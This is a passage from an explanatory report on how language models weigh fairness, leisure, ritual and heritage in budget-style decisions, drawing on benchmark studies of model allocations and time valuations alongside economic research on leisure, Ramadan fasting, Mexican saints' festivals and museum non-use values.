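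The explanations revealed little about how stable the votes were. When Yang and colleagues reversed the order of the projects, LLaMA-2's collective ranking changed drastically. Reversing only the identification numbers changed GPT-4's ranking and moved some of its least popular projects up. Each simulated voter still gave convincing reasons for its choices. A councillor reading one well-argued recommendation would not notice that numbering the projects differently might have changed it.

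Both models date from 2023, so their preferences are mainly of historical interest. A more lasting concern is that 180 answers from one model vary less than the opinions of 180 people. GPT-4 showed little or no support for three of the cultural projects, although some students had wanted them. Small traditions often depend on a minority who care deeply about them, and a panel of simulated voters may leave that minority out.

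### Are models utilitarian by default?

Art and ritual would be at a disadvantage in any budget if models simply favoured whatever produces the most. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) conclude that most language models have a strong utilitarian orientation by default, meaning that they favour the choice that produces the most total welfare, but the paper's results support a weaker conclusion.

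In the simulation, a model plays the mayor of a small town and assigns mathematics problems and factual questions to twelve team members, which are smaller language models. Each member earns a commission for every task it receives, whether or not its answer is right. The mayor sees the members' test scores at the start, and after each assignment it sees their record, the return so far and the inequality between them. The researchers tested 20 models on 63 sequences of 50 tasks.

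Shi and colleagues measured fairness as one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so a score of 1 means every member received the same number of tasks. They measured efficiency as correct answers divided by computing cost. A model's overall score in each simulation was its fairness multiplied by its efficiency. They also ran simple rules for comparison, three of which appear below.

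| Who assigned the tasks | Fairness | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 language models (lowest to highest) | 0.415–0.637 | 34.9–69.5 | 18.0–30.1 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| A rule that picks whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| A rule that picks from the most efficient members | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

All 20 models shared the tasks less equally than random choice did, so they favoured some members. But a mayor who cared only about output would follow the efficiency rule, and every model shared the tasks more equally than that rule did. The most efficient model reached only 57 per cent of the rule's efficiency. On the overall score, both simple rules beat every model, and random choice beat 15 of the 20.

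The models took a middle position partly because the prompt told them to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", so the results do not show what they would do by default. Some may also have tried to increase output but done so poorly. The models that people rate most highly in general conversation tended to rely on members' initial test scores, even when other members later performed better. Allocating work this way produces inequality without much extra output.

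"Utilitarian" is also a strange word for what the simulation measures, and the models' behaviour is better described as a moderate preference for output. The simulation measures efficiency by counting correct answers, but Shi and colleagues treat the number of tasks a member receives as that member's welfare. The commission for a task is the same whoever gets it, so a utilitarian who thought that a first commission does a person more good than a tenth would spread the work widely.

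Shi and colleagues add that models become more utilitarian when they have to reason briefly. But limiting reasoning to a single sentence seems to have made the models' allocations less equal without reliably making them more efficient. Inequality rose for eight of the nine models tested, while efficiency rose for only five, according to the paper's appendix.

Adding promised rewards for equal distribution or threatened penalties for inequality to the prompt raised the average fairness score by 0.08 and usually lowered efficiency. An official could presumably shift a model's priorities just as easily in a real budget. But assigning mathematics problems doesn't require choosing between different public purposes, and a model that favors productive workers might still fund the restoration of a chapel.

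### Fairness between people who ask for money

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested how models treat the people who receive the money. In it, 14 models divided $10,000 among people asking for help with medical bills, rent or education. The models included newer versions of all four families in the Spanish and German study. The typical model split the money equally every time when the appeals differed only in names suggesting different races, but in only 2 per cent of cases when the personal stories differed as well. Models may have recognised the names-only version as a test of discrimination.

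The reason a person needed help mattered much more than their name. People whose troubles had an outside cause, such as losing a job after months of weak sales, received $469 more on average than people whose troubles came from their own choices. People who blamed something stigmatised, such as drinking, received even less, unless they said they were getting treatment. Models almost never split the money equally in these comparisons, even when the cause was the only difference. Lukk did not test appeals for buildings or events, but a chapel damaged by a storm might receive more than one with a neglected roof.

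*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 150 people on whether a share of some goods was acceptable. In a typical question, four pirates have divided a treasure of ten objects, and the model plays one of the pirates. The models' answers matched people's 55 to 67 per cent of the time, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Models were stricter than people and more inclined to call a division fair only if no pirate would prefer another's share. One treasure includes a stone bust, but the prompt gives its value to the pirate as $31, so the model does not have to estimate what a sculpture is worth.

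## How do language models and economists value leisure?

Leisure is the easiest of the four goods to price, because people trade it for money whenever they accept or refuse an extra shift. Economists use such trades to estimate what free time is worth, and researchers have begun asking language models about similar trades. But these estimates don't show why people want free time, and most of the evidence on models concerns time spent in waiting rooms and on car journeys.

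### What output statistics leave out

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. It does not fully capture leisure, according to Equitable Growth's *Looking beyond GDP when measuring welfare*. If a town opens its park on Sundays, GDP includes the keeper's wages but not the value of the visitors' free time. GDP would rise if the visitors spent that time working overtime instead.

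The economists Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, proposed a measure that counts leisure. They imagine someone who will live as a random member of a country's population, without knowing in advance how rich, overworked or long-lived they will be. What share of American consumption would make this person indifferent between living in the United States and living in, say, France? That share, λ, is France's consumption-equivalent welfare. In the simplest version:

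$$\log\lambda=\frac{e_F-e_U}{e_U}\,u_F+(\log c_F-\log c_U)+\big(v(\ell_F)-v(\ell_U)\big)-\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_F^2-\sigma_U^2)$$

*F* stands for France and *U* for the United States. The first term covers life expectancy, *e*, weighted by the value of a year of French life, *u*. The second compares average consumption, *c*. The third compares the benefit, *v*, people get from ℓ, the share of waking hours they do not spend at work. The last is a deduction for inequality in consumption, σ².

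In Jones and Klenow's main settings, *v* equals −7.1 × (1 − ℓ)², where 1 − ℓ is the share of waking hours spent working, so the burden of work rises with the square of the hours. In the mid-2000s, the average American worked 877 hours a year and the average French person 535, counting children and pensioners. These are 15.0 and 9.2 per cent of the year's 5,840 waking hours. The formula therefore gives France an advantage of 0.10, worth roughly 10 per cent of consumption. The full calculation, which uses survey data on individuals and discounts later years of life, gives about 8 per cent.

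French income per person was 67 per cent of the American level, but French welfare was 92 per cent. Without the leisure term, welfare would have been about 85 per cent. Longer lives and lower inequality also helped France. Spreading work more evenly raised French welfare even more than working less did, because a burden that rises with the square of the hours falls hardest on the people who work longest.

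In Jones and Klenow's formula, leisure adds to welfare directly, whether or not it makes anyone healthier or more productive. But their "leisure" includes cooking and cleaning at home, and they took its weight from the labour market. They assumed that average American workers aged 25 to 55 choose their hours so that one more hour off is worth exactly the after-tax pay they give up for it.

### Putting a price on an hour

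A council deciding whether to open a park needs a monetary value for an hour of people's time, and economists usually start from the wage. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) lists some common choices from transport research: 25 per cent of the after-tax wage, 30 per cent of the pre-tax wage or, in low- and middle-income countries, about half the after-tax wage.

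Transport officials need these figures because much of the benefit of a new road or railway is time saved. In Britain, the Department for Transport's guidance, *TAG Unit A1.3 User and Provider Impacts*, gives separate values for working and non-working time. The cost saving approach, as Batley (2026) calls it in *Distribution Incidence Research*, values an hour saved on a business trip at the traveller's wage before tax. For other trips, researchers estimate willingness to pay, the most money travellers would give up for a quicker journey.

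In 2014 the department commissioned a new study, which surveyed about 11,500 travellers. It valued commuting time about 50 per cent above the previous official figure and other non-work time about 25 per cent below it, according to an entry in the REF, Britain's assessment of university research. This raised the value of a road that shortens the drive to work relative to one that shortens the drive to the seaside.

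### Fifty thousand hours in the park

Suppose that opening a park on Sundays gives residents 50,000 hours of leisure a year and costs £220,000. The average wage before tax is £20 an hour in one town and £12 in another. In the table, each hour of leisure is valued at 30 per cent of the town's average wage, and the benefit-cost ratio is the total value of the hours divided by the cost. A ratio below one means the cost exceeds the measured benefits.

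| | Richer town | Poorer town |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one hour | £6.00 | £3.60 |
| Value of 50,000 hours | £300,000 | £180,000 |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 1.36 | 0.82 |
| Value at a standard £4.80 an hour | £240,000 | £240,000 |
| Value with distributional weights | £240,000 | £240,000 |

By this calculation, the richer town should open its park and the poorer town should not, although both would get the same number of hours. The calculation assumes that poorer residents would give up less money for the park, not that they would enjoy it less. The result also depends on the fraction of wages used. At 50 per cent of the same wages, the poorer town's hours would be worth £300,000 and its park would pass.

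One remedy is to use the same value for everyone. The table uses £4.80, which is 30 per cent of £16, the midpoint of the two towns' wages. Batley describes Britain's current approach to non-work travel as using a similar "equity" value. But a standard value can make people pay more for something than they would choose to. If the poorer town's residents would give up only £180,000 for the park and the council taxes them £220,000 to fund it, they are worse off by their own valuation. This objection is weaker if the national government pays, though residents might still prefer the money to be spent on something else.

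Another remedy is to use distributional weights, which count a pound of benefit for more when it goes to someone poorer. A simple weight is the £16 wage divided by the town's own wage, which gives 0.8 for the richer town and 1.33 for the poorer one. Both parks are then worth £240,000 again, because the weight cancels out the effect of the town's wage on the value of an hour. If the weight fell faster as income rose, the poorer town's park would be worth more.

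But analysts have to weight costs as well as benefits, so weighting raises the benefit-cost ratio of the poorer town's park only if someone richer pays for it. If the town pays for its own park, the same weight multiplies both benefits and costs, and the ratio stays at 0.82.

Weights are also hard to apply. Batley, reporting to the Department for Transport, found only a handful of British transport models that divide travellers by income, and the available income data were too coarse for most of the models' detail. It is hard to tell who ends up with the benefit. Better transport can raise rents, as could a popular park, so a landlord may gain what an analyst has credited to a poor tenant. A weighted benefit-cost ratio is on a different scale from an ordinary one, so officials can't compare a weighted project with an unweighted one. Batley reports that governments rarely use such weights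 in official policy work and never use them in transport, but still finds the case for them persuasive.

Neither remedy deals with the more basic problem that Sunday visitors would have had the afternoon free anyway. The park gives them a better way to spend that time rather than 50,000 extra hours, and a value for time saved in traffic may be a poor guide to that improvement. Many visitors will also be children or pensioners, who have no wage to take a fraction of.

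### What models accept for an hour's wait

Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, developed a way to infer the price a language model puts on someone's time. The model acts as an assistant to a user who has just arrived for a prepaid appointment and has nothing else to do that day. The user can get some money back for waiting, and the model must answer yes or no on the user's behalf. The researchers varied the offer to estimate the amount at which the model would accept in half of cases.

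To accept a 60-minute wait on a user's behalf, six now-outdated language models required between €0.20 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and €11.09 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Five of the six required more when the user was hungry and waiting for a food delivery, and Claude's price rose to €52.47. Some answers are hard to interpret as valuations. A model could turn down €1,000 for no wait, and Llama 3.3's price went from under €1 in English to over €1,000 in Chinese.

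He and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, repeated the waiting task in 2026 with newer models and changed only the user's country. They covered all 193 UN members, made 49 evenly spaced offers between $1 and $25, and ran the experiment five times. They also tried three wordings of the request. The table gives the average amount at which each model switched from refusing to accepting, and the share of the variation between countries that average income explains.

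| Model | Africa (US$) | Europe (US$) | Variation explained by mean income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 20.7 | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.3 | 6.6 | 82% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.1 | 6.3 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.6 | 8.8 | 39% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 16.5 | 18.5 | 24% |
| Average | 7.5 | 12.2 | – |

All five models set the highest price for Europeans' time. Four set the lowest for Africans' time, and Mistral set its lowest for South Americans'. DeepSeek and GLM valued time much as an economist would by multiplying the wage by a fraction. He and colleagues suggest that these models may have learned the link between time and earnings from text on related topics. A survey-based measure of patience in each country explained much less of the variation, under 30 per cent for every model.

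The other three models are harder to interpret because their answers changed when the researchers reworded the request. With the first two wordings, Mistral's averages for the continents were between about $9 and $18. With the third, it gave $25 for every country. Because $25 was the highest offer, its real price may have been higher. Claude also gave $25 for most countries with the third wording. GPT's prices were almost the same everywhere with the first wording but varied with the other two.

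He and colleagues take no position on whether the regional gap is unfair. The gap may be sensible in a personal assistant. Someone who lives on $5 a day might be glad to earn $3 by sitting in a waiting room, and an assistant that held out for $12 would cost them more than half a day's income. It would be more troubling in a policy advisor. If GLM valued public recreation this way, an hour in an African park would count for about a sixth as much as an hour in a European one.

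### Travel time at different wages

Models' valuations do not always follow income so closely. Yan, Liu and Yin (2025), in *Valuing Time in Silicon*, asked GPT-4o to rank 13 driving routes that differed in price, journey time and whether there were trucks on the road. The prompt gave the driver's wage, age, sex and education, and the purpose of the trip. The researchers used the rankings to calculate how much money the model would trade for an hour of travel time.

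Given the routes and prices from an earlier study of people, GPT-4o valued an hour at $7.92 on average. The human estimates, adjusted for inflation, ranged from $6.02 to $10.56. But the model's answers varied less with income than people's do. It valued an hour at $6.74 for a driver earning $15 an hour (45 per cent of the wage) and $8.77 for one earning $50 (18 per cent). If that pattern held, an hour in the poorer town's park would be worth about 11 per cent less than an hour in the richer town's, compared with 40 per cent less in the table above.

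Yan and colleagues treat this flatness as a shortcoming, and it is one if the aim is to imitate travellers. A council might prefer it because it is close to applying one standard value to everyone. But the experiment provides no evidence that a concern for fairness produced GPT-4o's flat response, which could simply mean that the model largely overlooked the wage.

The model also valued time on leisure trips 10 to 14 per cent less than time on business trips, much as people do. An advisor that had learned the same weighting might favour a commuter road over a route to the coast, even for a council that cared about both equally.

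How closely the model's value of time matches people's depends on the prices it is shown. When Yan and colleagues raised the tolls, the model's value of time rose. Take a young woman with a degree who earns $25 an hour and is travelling on business. Their results imply that her time is valued at about $8 an hour with the cheapest set of routes and about $43 with the most expensive, well above her wage. People's answers also shift with the prices they see, so this is partly a weakness of the method. Whatever the cause, an official could not take a single figure from such a test and multiply it by 50,000 hours.

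Both experiments put a price on lost time, one through compensation for a delay and the other through a toll for a faster road. A model that treats leisure only as rest before the next shift could give the same answers as one that treats it as the point of having a job, so neither experiment shows why a model values leisure.

### Hours, hardship and enjoyment at work

Tests of what models advise about holidays, shorter working weeks or public recreation seem to be missing. The nearest studies are about jobs.

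Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, gave eight language models choices from a real hiring experiment. Applicants to a call centre had chosen between an ordinary nine-to-five office job and one with a different arrangement, such as working from home or choosing how many hours to work, up to 40 a week, with varying pay for each job. As the pay gap changed, people's choices shifted gradually from one job to the other, whereas the language models tended to switch all at once.

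Some people will give up a lot of pay for control over their time, and others none. A model that nearly always gives the same answer doesn't reflect that variation, much as GPT-4's simulated voters in Zurich left out projects that a minority of students wanted. Saxena and colleagues got closer to the pattern of human answers with the best "decision models", newer systems that give a probability for each option instead of writing text.

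Language models can do better at matching average preferences. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) showed pairs of life stories to GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers randomly varied income, age at death and whether the story mentioned work hardships such as stress, irregular hours or career setbacks. The income that GPT-5.4 would give up to avoid such hardships was within 50 per cent of the human figure, and the difference could have been due to chance. The model could not have copied the human results, because they had not been published. But irregular hours were only one of several hardships, and although the stories described people's hobbies, the researchers did not vary these separately.

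*Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, November 2026) comes closest to testing whether language models value an experience apart from its results. In the study, 800 people and 21 language models played a manager who assigns projects either to an employee or to an AI system. For each project, the manager saw how accurate the employee and the AI system would be, and how much the employee would enjoy the project compared with their usual work, on a scale from −100 to 100. The instructions said that the accuracy figures already accounted for effort and that each project would go to a different employee, so the manager had little reason to treat enjoyment as a means to better work or to keeping staff.

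In the first experiment, which did not mention what was at stake, people needed about 3.5 points of enjoyment to make up for one point of accuracy. Most models also gave up some accuracy for enjoyment, though eight needed significantly more enjoyment than people did. The second experiment labelled each project as low, medium or high stakes. People needed about 3 points of enjoyment per point of accuracy at low stakes and 6 at high stakes, and most models changed far more. Of the 21 models, 17 gave enjoyment more weight than people did at low stakes, and 19 gave it less at high stakes. Five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and two versions of DeepSeek V4, always chose the more accurate worker at high stakes when accuracy and enjoyment conflicted.

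The employee was at work in every case, and Collins and colleagues leave the choice between labour and leisure to future research. If the pattern carries over to public budgets, though, the weight a model gives to residents' enjoyment could depend heavily on the other options. It might be generous when a council is choosing between a bandstand and a boating lake, but almost nothing when a clinic is also an option.

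## How do language models treat ritual and tradition?

A ritual can lower a country's economic output while making the people who practise it happier. Economists have found this effect for the Ramadan fast, and saints' festivals in Mexico may have a similar one. An AI policy advisor that measured only income would count both as losses. Nobody seems to have tested language models on such cases, though several research teams have measured how much weight models give to tradition and related values. Their results vary with the model, the wording of the task and the scoring method.

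### Longer fasts, slower growth

During Ramadan, Muslims go without food and drink from dawn to sunset. The Islamic calendar follows the moon, so the month starts 10 or 11 days earlier each year and passes through all the seasons in about 33 years. The daily fast is longer in Turkey than in Bangladesh, which is closer to the equator, when Ramadan falls in the northern summer, and shorter when it falls in winter.

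Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott (2015), in *Does Religion Affect Economic Growth and Happiness?*, used this pattern to isolate the effect of fasting. Because a country's economy does not affect its latitude or the phases of the moon, they could test whether a country grew more slowly when its fast was unusually long, after accounting for its usual growth rate and anything that affected all countries that year.

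In 29 countries where at least three-quarters of people were Muslim, a 10 per cent longer daily Ramadan fast reduced that year's growth in output per worker by about 1.2 percentage points. When Ramadan falls in midsummer, the daily fast is 1.4 hours longer in Turkey than in Bangladesh, enough to lower Turkey's growth by just over one percentage point relative to Bangladesh's. Countries with small Muslim minorities showed no clear effect, which makes it less likely that something other than fasting explains the result.

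The same method gave the opposite result for happiness. Using survey answers from about 72,000 Muslims in 83 countries, Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that the extra 1.4 hours would make Turkish Muslims about five percentage points more likely to call themselves happy. Their life satisfaction figures imply a rise of 12 to 14 points, which seems large for such a small change. Very few interviews took place during Ramadan, so the answers do not just reflect people's mood that month.

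Their explanation is that people get more from shared worship when the others are committed. A harder fast discourages less committed people and brings the rest closer together. The survey data fit this account. After longer fasts, fewer people were active members of religious organisations, and mosque attendance fell among people whose backgrounds predicted weak commitment but rose among the rest. If the explanation is right, the ritual works partly because it is hard, and an easier version might bring less benefit. However, people also became less trusting of others in general after longer fasts.

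Daylight determines the length of the Ramadan fast, but governments and employers decide whether to shorten the working day. An advisor with only growth figures would probably recommend against shortening it, while one that looked at life satisfaction, another measure of welfare, might recommend it. The study tested neither policy. It compared longer fasts with shorter ones, and Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott warn that it would be absurd to extend the results to a world without Ramadan. The gap between the two countries reverses when Ramadan falls in winter, so neither falls behind over the full cycle.

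### Festivals at planting and harvest

A ritual that falls at a bad time every year can do lasting harm. Mexican towns honour a patron saint with a festival, usually on the date the Vatican assigns to that saint. Spanish colonisers chose many of the saints centuries ago, sometimes because a saint resembled a local god or because the conquerors had arrived on that saint's day. *Religious Festivals and Economic Development* (Montero and Yang, 2022) found no sign that anyone had considered the farming calendar.

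They compared municipalities in the same state by whether the festival fell in the 30 days before the best date for planting maize or the 30 days after the best date for harvesting it. They used the Vatican's festival dates and crop dates estimated from climate and geography, because towns could have adjusted when they actually celebrated or planted, which would distort the comparison.

Where the festival clashed with farming, household income in 2010 was roughly 20 per cent lower. These places also had less productive farms and a larger share of workers in agriculture. Montero and Yang argue that festivals took time and money away from the fields when both were most needed. The yearly loss could have been too small to notice, since annual growth just 0.1 percentage points slower would produce a gap of about 20 per cent over 200 years.

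The same municipalities had lower income inequality. Their residents took part in religious groups more often and were more likely to call religion important. Montero and Yang conclude that the net effect on welfare is ambiguous. Unlike the Ramadan study, theirs did not estimate the effect on happiness, so its results don't show whether residents were better off overall.

An advisor that looked only at income would tell the town to move its festival. That is more sensible than telling the town to abolish it, because the study compared festivals on different dates and did not compare them with towns that hold none. The town may still not welcome the advice, since the festival is held on its patron saint's day. In the few recorded cases where a community changed its patron, the reason was a disaster such as a flood or an earthquake. It is also unclear how far the finding applies elsewhere.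 Yang predicts similar results for Hindu festivals in India or saints' days in Peru, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research's *Religious festivals in Mexico may have an unexpected economic impact*.

Montero and Yang cite one historian's figures suggesting that local governments in the Valley of Mexico once spent three-quarters of their yearly revenue on festivals. In the 1790s, the colonial government limited this spending, calling the excesses "superfluous and vicious". The festivals continued, but households began taking turns to pay for them. In one village in 1973, sponsors spent an average of about $2,200 each in 2020 prices, and villagers elsewhere sold land to meet their obligations. An advisor that looked only at public accounts would have recorded the cut as a saving, although much of the cost had moved to families.

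### Tradition among Schwartz's ten values

Most research on how language models treat tradition uses the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who identified ten basic values that people in many countries recognise: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. In Schwartz's surveys, people report how important each value is to them.

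He arranged the values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Tradition means respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion. Its neighbours are conformity, which means holding back from acts that would upset people or break social norms, and security, which covers safety, order and belonging. These three make up "conservation". Self-direction and stimulation are on the opposite side, under "openness to change".

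The three conservation values are closely related, so it is easy to mistake one for another. A model that favours order and good manners may seem to value tradition without giving any special weight to rituals such as processions.

### The morals of fourteen novels

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, looked for these values in the lessons that people and models draw from stories. They took plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, and used machine translation to produce each summary in 14 languages. For each of the 196 texts, three people who spoke the language and lived in a matching region each wrote a short moral, as did GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wu and Piper then used both models to label every moral with the Schwartz values it expressed. The table gives the percentage of morals with each label.

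| Value | Model doing the labelling | People's morals | GPT-4o's morals | Gemini's morals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | GPT-4o | 1.2 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Tradition | Gemini | 11.1 | 3.1 | 7.7 |
| Conformity | GPT-4o | 6.8 | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| Conformity | Gemini | 24.3 | 26.5 | 28.1 |
| Security | GPT-4o | 17.3 | 44.9 | 24.0 |
| Security | Gemini | 65.1 | 73.0 | 70.4 |

Both models' morals expressed security and conformity more often than people's did, whichever model did the labelling, though the differences for conformity were small. Gemini's morals expressed tradition more often than people's according to GPT-4o's labels, but less often according to Gemini's own. A researcher could use this one study to report either that models lean towards conservation values or that they neglect tradition.

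GPT-4o applied the tradition label to only seven of the 588 human morals, two of its own and six of Gemini's. Gemini applied the label much more freely. It even counted a moral about internal division destroying a civilisation as an expression of tradition, which GPT-4o did not.

The models' style also affects the comparison. GPT-4o found none of the ten values in 36 per cent of the morals people wrote, compared with fewer than 3 per cent of those the models wrote. People wrote lines such as "Fate takes strange paths", which are hard to classify, while models tended to name a principle. A model can therefore score higher on a value just by being more explicit about it.

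The language of the prompt also matters. Wu and Piper first instructed the models in English to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country, then repeated the task with instructions in that country's language. The local-language instructions made GPT-4o's morals more alike across languages and Gemini's less alike. With English instructions, GPT-4o attributed family decline to prejudice and jealousy in its Czech moral for a Brazilian novel. With Czech instructions, it added that the decline came despite the rich history and traditions around the family. This is only one example, and the value counts cover a single set of prompts, so it is unknown how prompt language affects the models' treatment of tradition.

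With either kind of prompt, the two models' morals varied less between languages than people's did. GPT-4o's moral for one story included the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages. This uniformity may be a bigger problem for ritual than a low tradition score, because rituals differ so much from place to place. A model could respect tradition in general and still describe every town's procession the same way.

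### Ranking 140 principles

A writer can endorse tradition in a story's moral without giving anything up. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) used a method that forces a trade-off. They wrote 140 moral statements based mainly on Schwartz's later, more detailed list of 19 values. Thirty-five people sorted them into nine columns, from −4 for the principles they found most unacceptable to +4 for the most important. Each column had a fixed number of places, and only 56 statements could go above zero, so moving one up meant moving another down. Twelve language models ranked the same statements, and a program divided each ranking into the same nine columns.

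Ten of the statements concern tradition. One is "It is morally valuable to preserve important cultural traditions and rituals", and others are about the value of protecting heritage sites and of rituals that connect people to something larger than themselves. They are weighed against 42 statements about justice and the welfare of people in general. As with the 72 budget lines for Spain and Germany, the mix of items on the list may affect where tradition ranks.

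For most of the models, the study reports how closely their pattern of rankings across the ten tradition statements matched people's, but not how high they ranked those statements. Overall, the models' priorities had little in common with people's. Zheng and colleagues found three typical orderings among the participants and compared each model's average ranking with the closest one. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33.

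Some models also gave inconsistent rankings. When GPT-5.1 received the same prompt repeatedly, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.47, even on the setting meant to make its answers most consistent. When the researchers reworded the prompt, the average rankings from the two wordings correlated at only 0.10 on that setting and 0.30 on a more variable one. This check used just three runs per wording, but it suggests that a single tradition score for GPT-5.1 would mean little. Two Qwen models gave the same ranking every time, which is not necessarily better, because a model that copied the list in a fixed order would be just as consistent.

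### Growth against connection

More people ask chatbots for advice about their own lives than ask them to rank moral principles. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums, covering careers, friendship, and advice from men and from women. Each dilemma has two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o labelled the main value behind each option, in this example fulfilment and stability.

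This produced 2,288 different values, from which the researchers built four broad groups: exploration and growth, achievement and impact, security and stability, and benevolence and connection. Three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash) then made a forced choice in every dilemma.

Chen and colleagues calculated how often each group of values won. For two groups *i* and *j*, the pairwise win rate is

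$$R_{ij}=\frac{\text{number of times the model prefers } i \text{ to } j}{\text{number of dilemmas in which } i \text{ and } j \text{ conflict}}$$

and the overall rate for *i* is the average against the other three groups:

$$R_i=\tfrac{1}{3}\,(R_{ij}+R_{ik}+R_{il})$$

Suppose a model chose growth over security in 55 per cent of the relevant dilemmas, over achievement in 50 per cent and over connection in 63 per cent. Growth's overall win rate would be the average of these three rates, 56 per cent. Each pairing counts equally, even if one conflict is much rarer than the others.

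Connection had the lowest win rate for all three models. Growth beat both connection and security, but growth and achievement did not clearly differ. The preference for growth over connection also appeared within each forum, although DeepSeek's preference on the men's forum could have been due to chance. Reversing the order of the two options left about 92.5 per cent of choices unchanged, so these preferences were much steadier than GPT-5.1's rankings.

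Tradition is not one of the four groups. Chen and colleagues match security and stability to Schwartz's conservation values, so respect for custom would probably belong in that group, while loyalty to the people one celebrates with would count as connection. The models favoured growth over both. But the researchers did not have people choose between the same options, so the result does not show that models favour growth more than people do. The options may also differ in quality. If many of the connection options meant staying with an unreliable friend or an unkind partner, rejecting them could be good advice.

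The findings are about private decisions, but these can also affect a ritual. A small-town procession needs people to carry the statue and cook the meal. If advice from models regularly encourages young residents to leave for better opportunities, it could weaken the procession even if the council never consults a model. No one has measured this effect, and many of those residents might have left anyway.

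### From a value score to a festival's grant

A model with a low tradition score would not necessarily cut the procession's funding, and the people in Zheng and colleagues' study show why. The table gives the positions of five statements in the study's three typical orderings. Of the 35 participants, 22 were closest to the ordering that the researchers named Empathic Protection, eight to Civic Decency and five to Liberty and Accountability.

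| Statement, in short | Empathic Protection | Civic Decency | Liberty and Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving cultural traditions and rituals is valuable | 0 | −3 | +1 |
| Rituals that connect us to something larger have value | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Protecting heritage sites is a duty to past and future | +3 | −2 | 0 |
| A good society does not leave vulnerable people to suffer alone | 0 | 0 | +4 |
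| A society that tolerates widespread homelessness and hunger is failing | −4 | −1 | −2 |

In the most common ordering, protecting heritage sites is seven columns above the statement about homelessness and hunger. These 22 people would probably still feed the hungry before repairing a chapel. Some may have misread the task and put the statement at the bottom because they found hunger itself unacceptable, and others may have disliked its harsh tone. If people's scores can't predict how they would spend money, a model's scores should be treated with the same caution. Zheng and colleagues don't claim that their rankings predict decisions, and stated values can differ from behaviour in both models and people.

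A questionnaire measures how important a model considers tradition in general, so even a perfectly accurate score would leave out cost, and a council has to decide what to do with its next £20,000. A model could rank health far above tradition and still fund the procession, because the money might save it from lapsing but barely change what the clinic can do. It could also rank tradition highly and refuse the grant on the grounds that local families have always paid, as families did in Mexico after the 1790s.

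Festivals also serve several of Schwartz's values. Residents enjoy the day (hedonism) and help their neighbours (benevolence). Belonging is part of security, the value that appeared more often in both models' story morals than in people's. A model could recommend the grant for any of these reasons, even if it gave no weight to custom.

A model's reason for supporting the procession would still affect its advice. A model that supports it only because it brings people together should accept a cheaper street party instead, while one that values the tradition itself would count its loss against the swap. None of these studies offered a model that choice.

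## How does cost-benefit analysis put a price on art and heritage?

A cost-benefit analysis adds up a project's benefits and costs in money, so it can include a medieval wall painting only if someone puts a price on it. Because nobody sells the painting's survival, economists ask people in surveys what they would pay to preserve it, a method called contingent valuation. The answers can decide whether a project looks worthwhile, as they did for a planned road tunnel at Stonehenge, but they can also change severalfold when researchers reword the question.

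### Value to people who never visit

People who look at the wall painting or marry in the chapel get use value from the chapel. Others never visit but still want it kept. Economists call the value it has for them non-use value and divide it into three kinds. Existence value comes from knowing the chapel is still there, altruistic value from knowing other people can enjoy it now, and bequest value from knowing later generations will be able to.

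The boundary between use and non-use value is a little blurred. Someone might pay to keep the chapel in case he wants to visit one day, which economists call option value. *Applications of non-use values in the context of culture and heritage report* (2026), a study for the UK's Department for Culture, Media and Sport, says earlier research disagreed on whether option value belongs with non-use value. Analysts also risk double counting when they include altruistic value, because they may already have counted the visitors' enjoyment as use value.

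Non-use value is different from final value, which is the value a thing has for its own sake. Someone who gives money so that schoolchildren can learn from a museum is paying for an effect. In the DCMS surveys, the most common reason people gave for supporting a museum they did not visit was its importance to future generations. Existence value comes closer to final value, but surveys still measure it by what living people would give up. Susan Wolf thought the loss of a fine painter could be a shame even if nobody was worse off. That loss would enter the calculation only if someone in the sample agreed with her and offered to pay.

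### From a question to a national total

For the museum study, the consultancy Alma Economics surveyed more than 13,000 UK adults about the Natural History Museum in London and two museums in Liverpool. Questionnaires of this kind start by describing what is at stake. Respondents read that the Natural History Museum has 80 million specimens, including meteorites from Mars and material from the dodo, and that about 370 scientists work there. They were then asked the most they would pay, through a donation or a tax increase, to secure the museum's future, and chose an amount from a list called a payment card.

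To isolate non-use value, the researchers excluded anyone who had visited in the previous three years. People who had visited four years earlier or planned to go the next summer could still take part, and the chance of a future visit was one of the more common reasons for paying. The researchers averaged the answers, including the zeros. One group of 781 people said what they would pay each year with no end date. Their average was £11.95, the figure in the study's summary.

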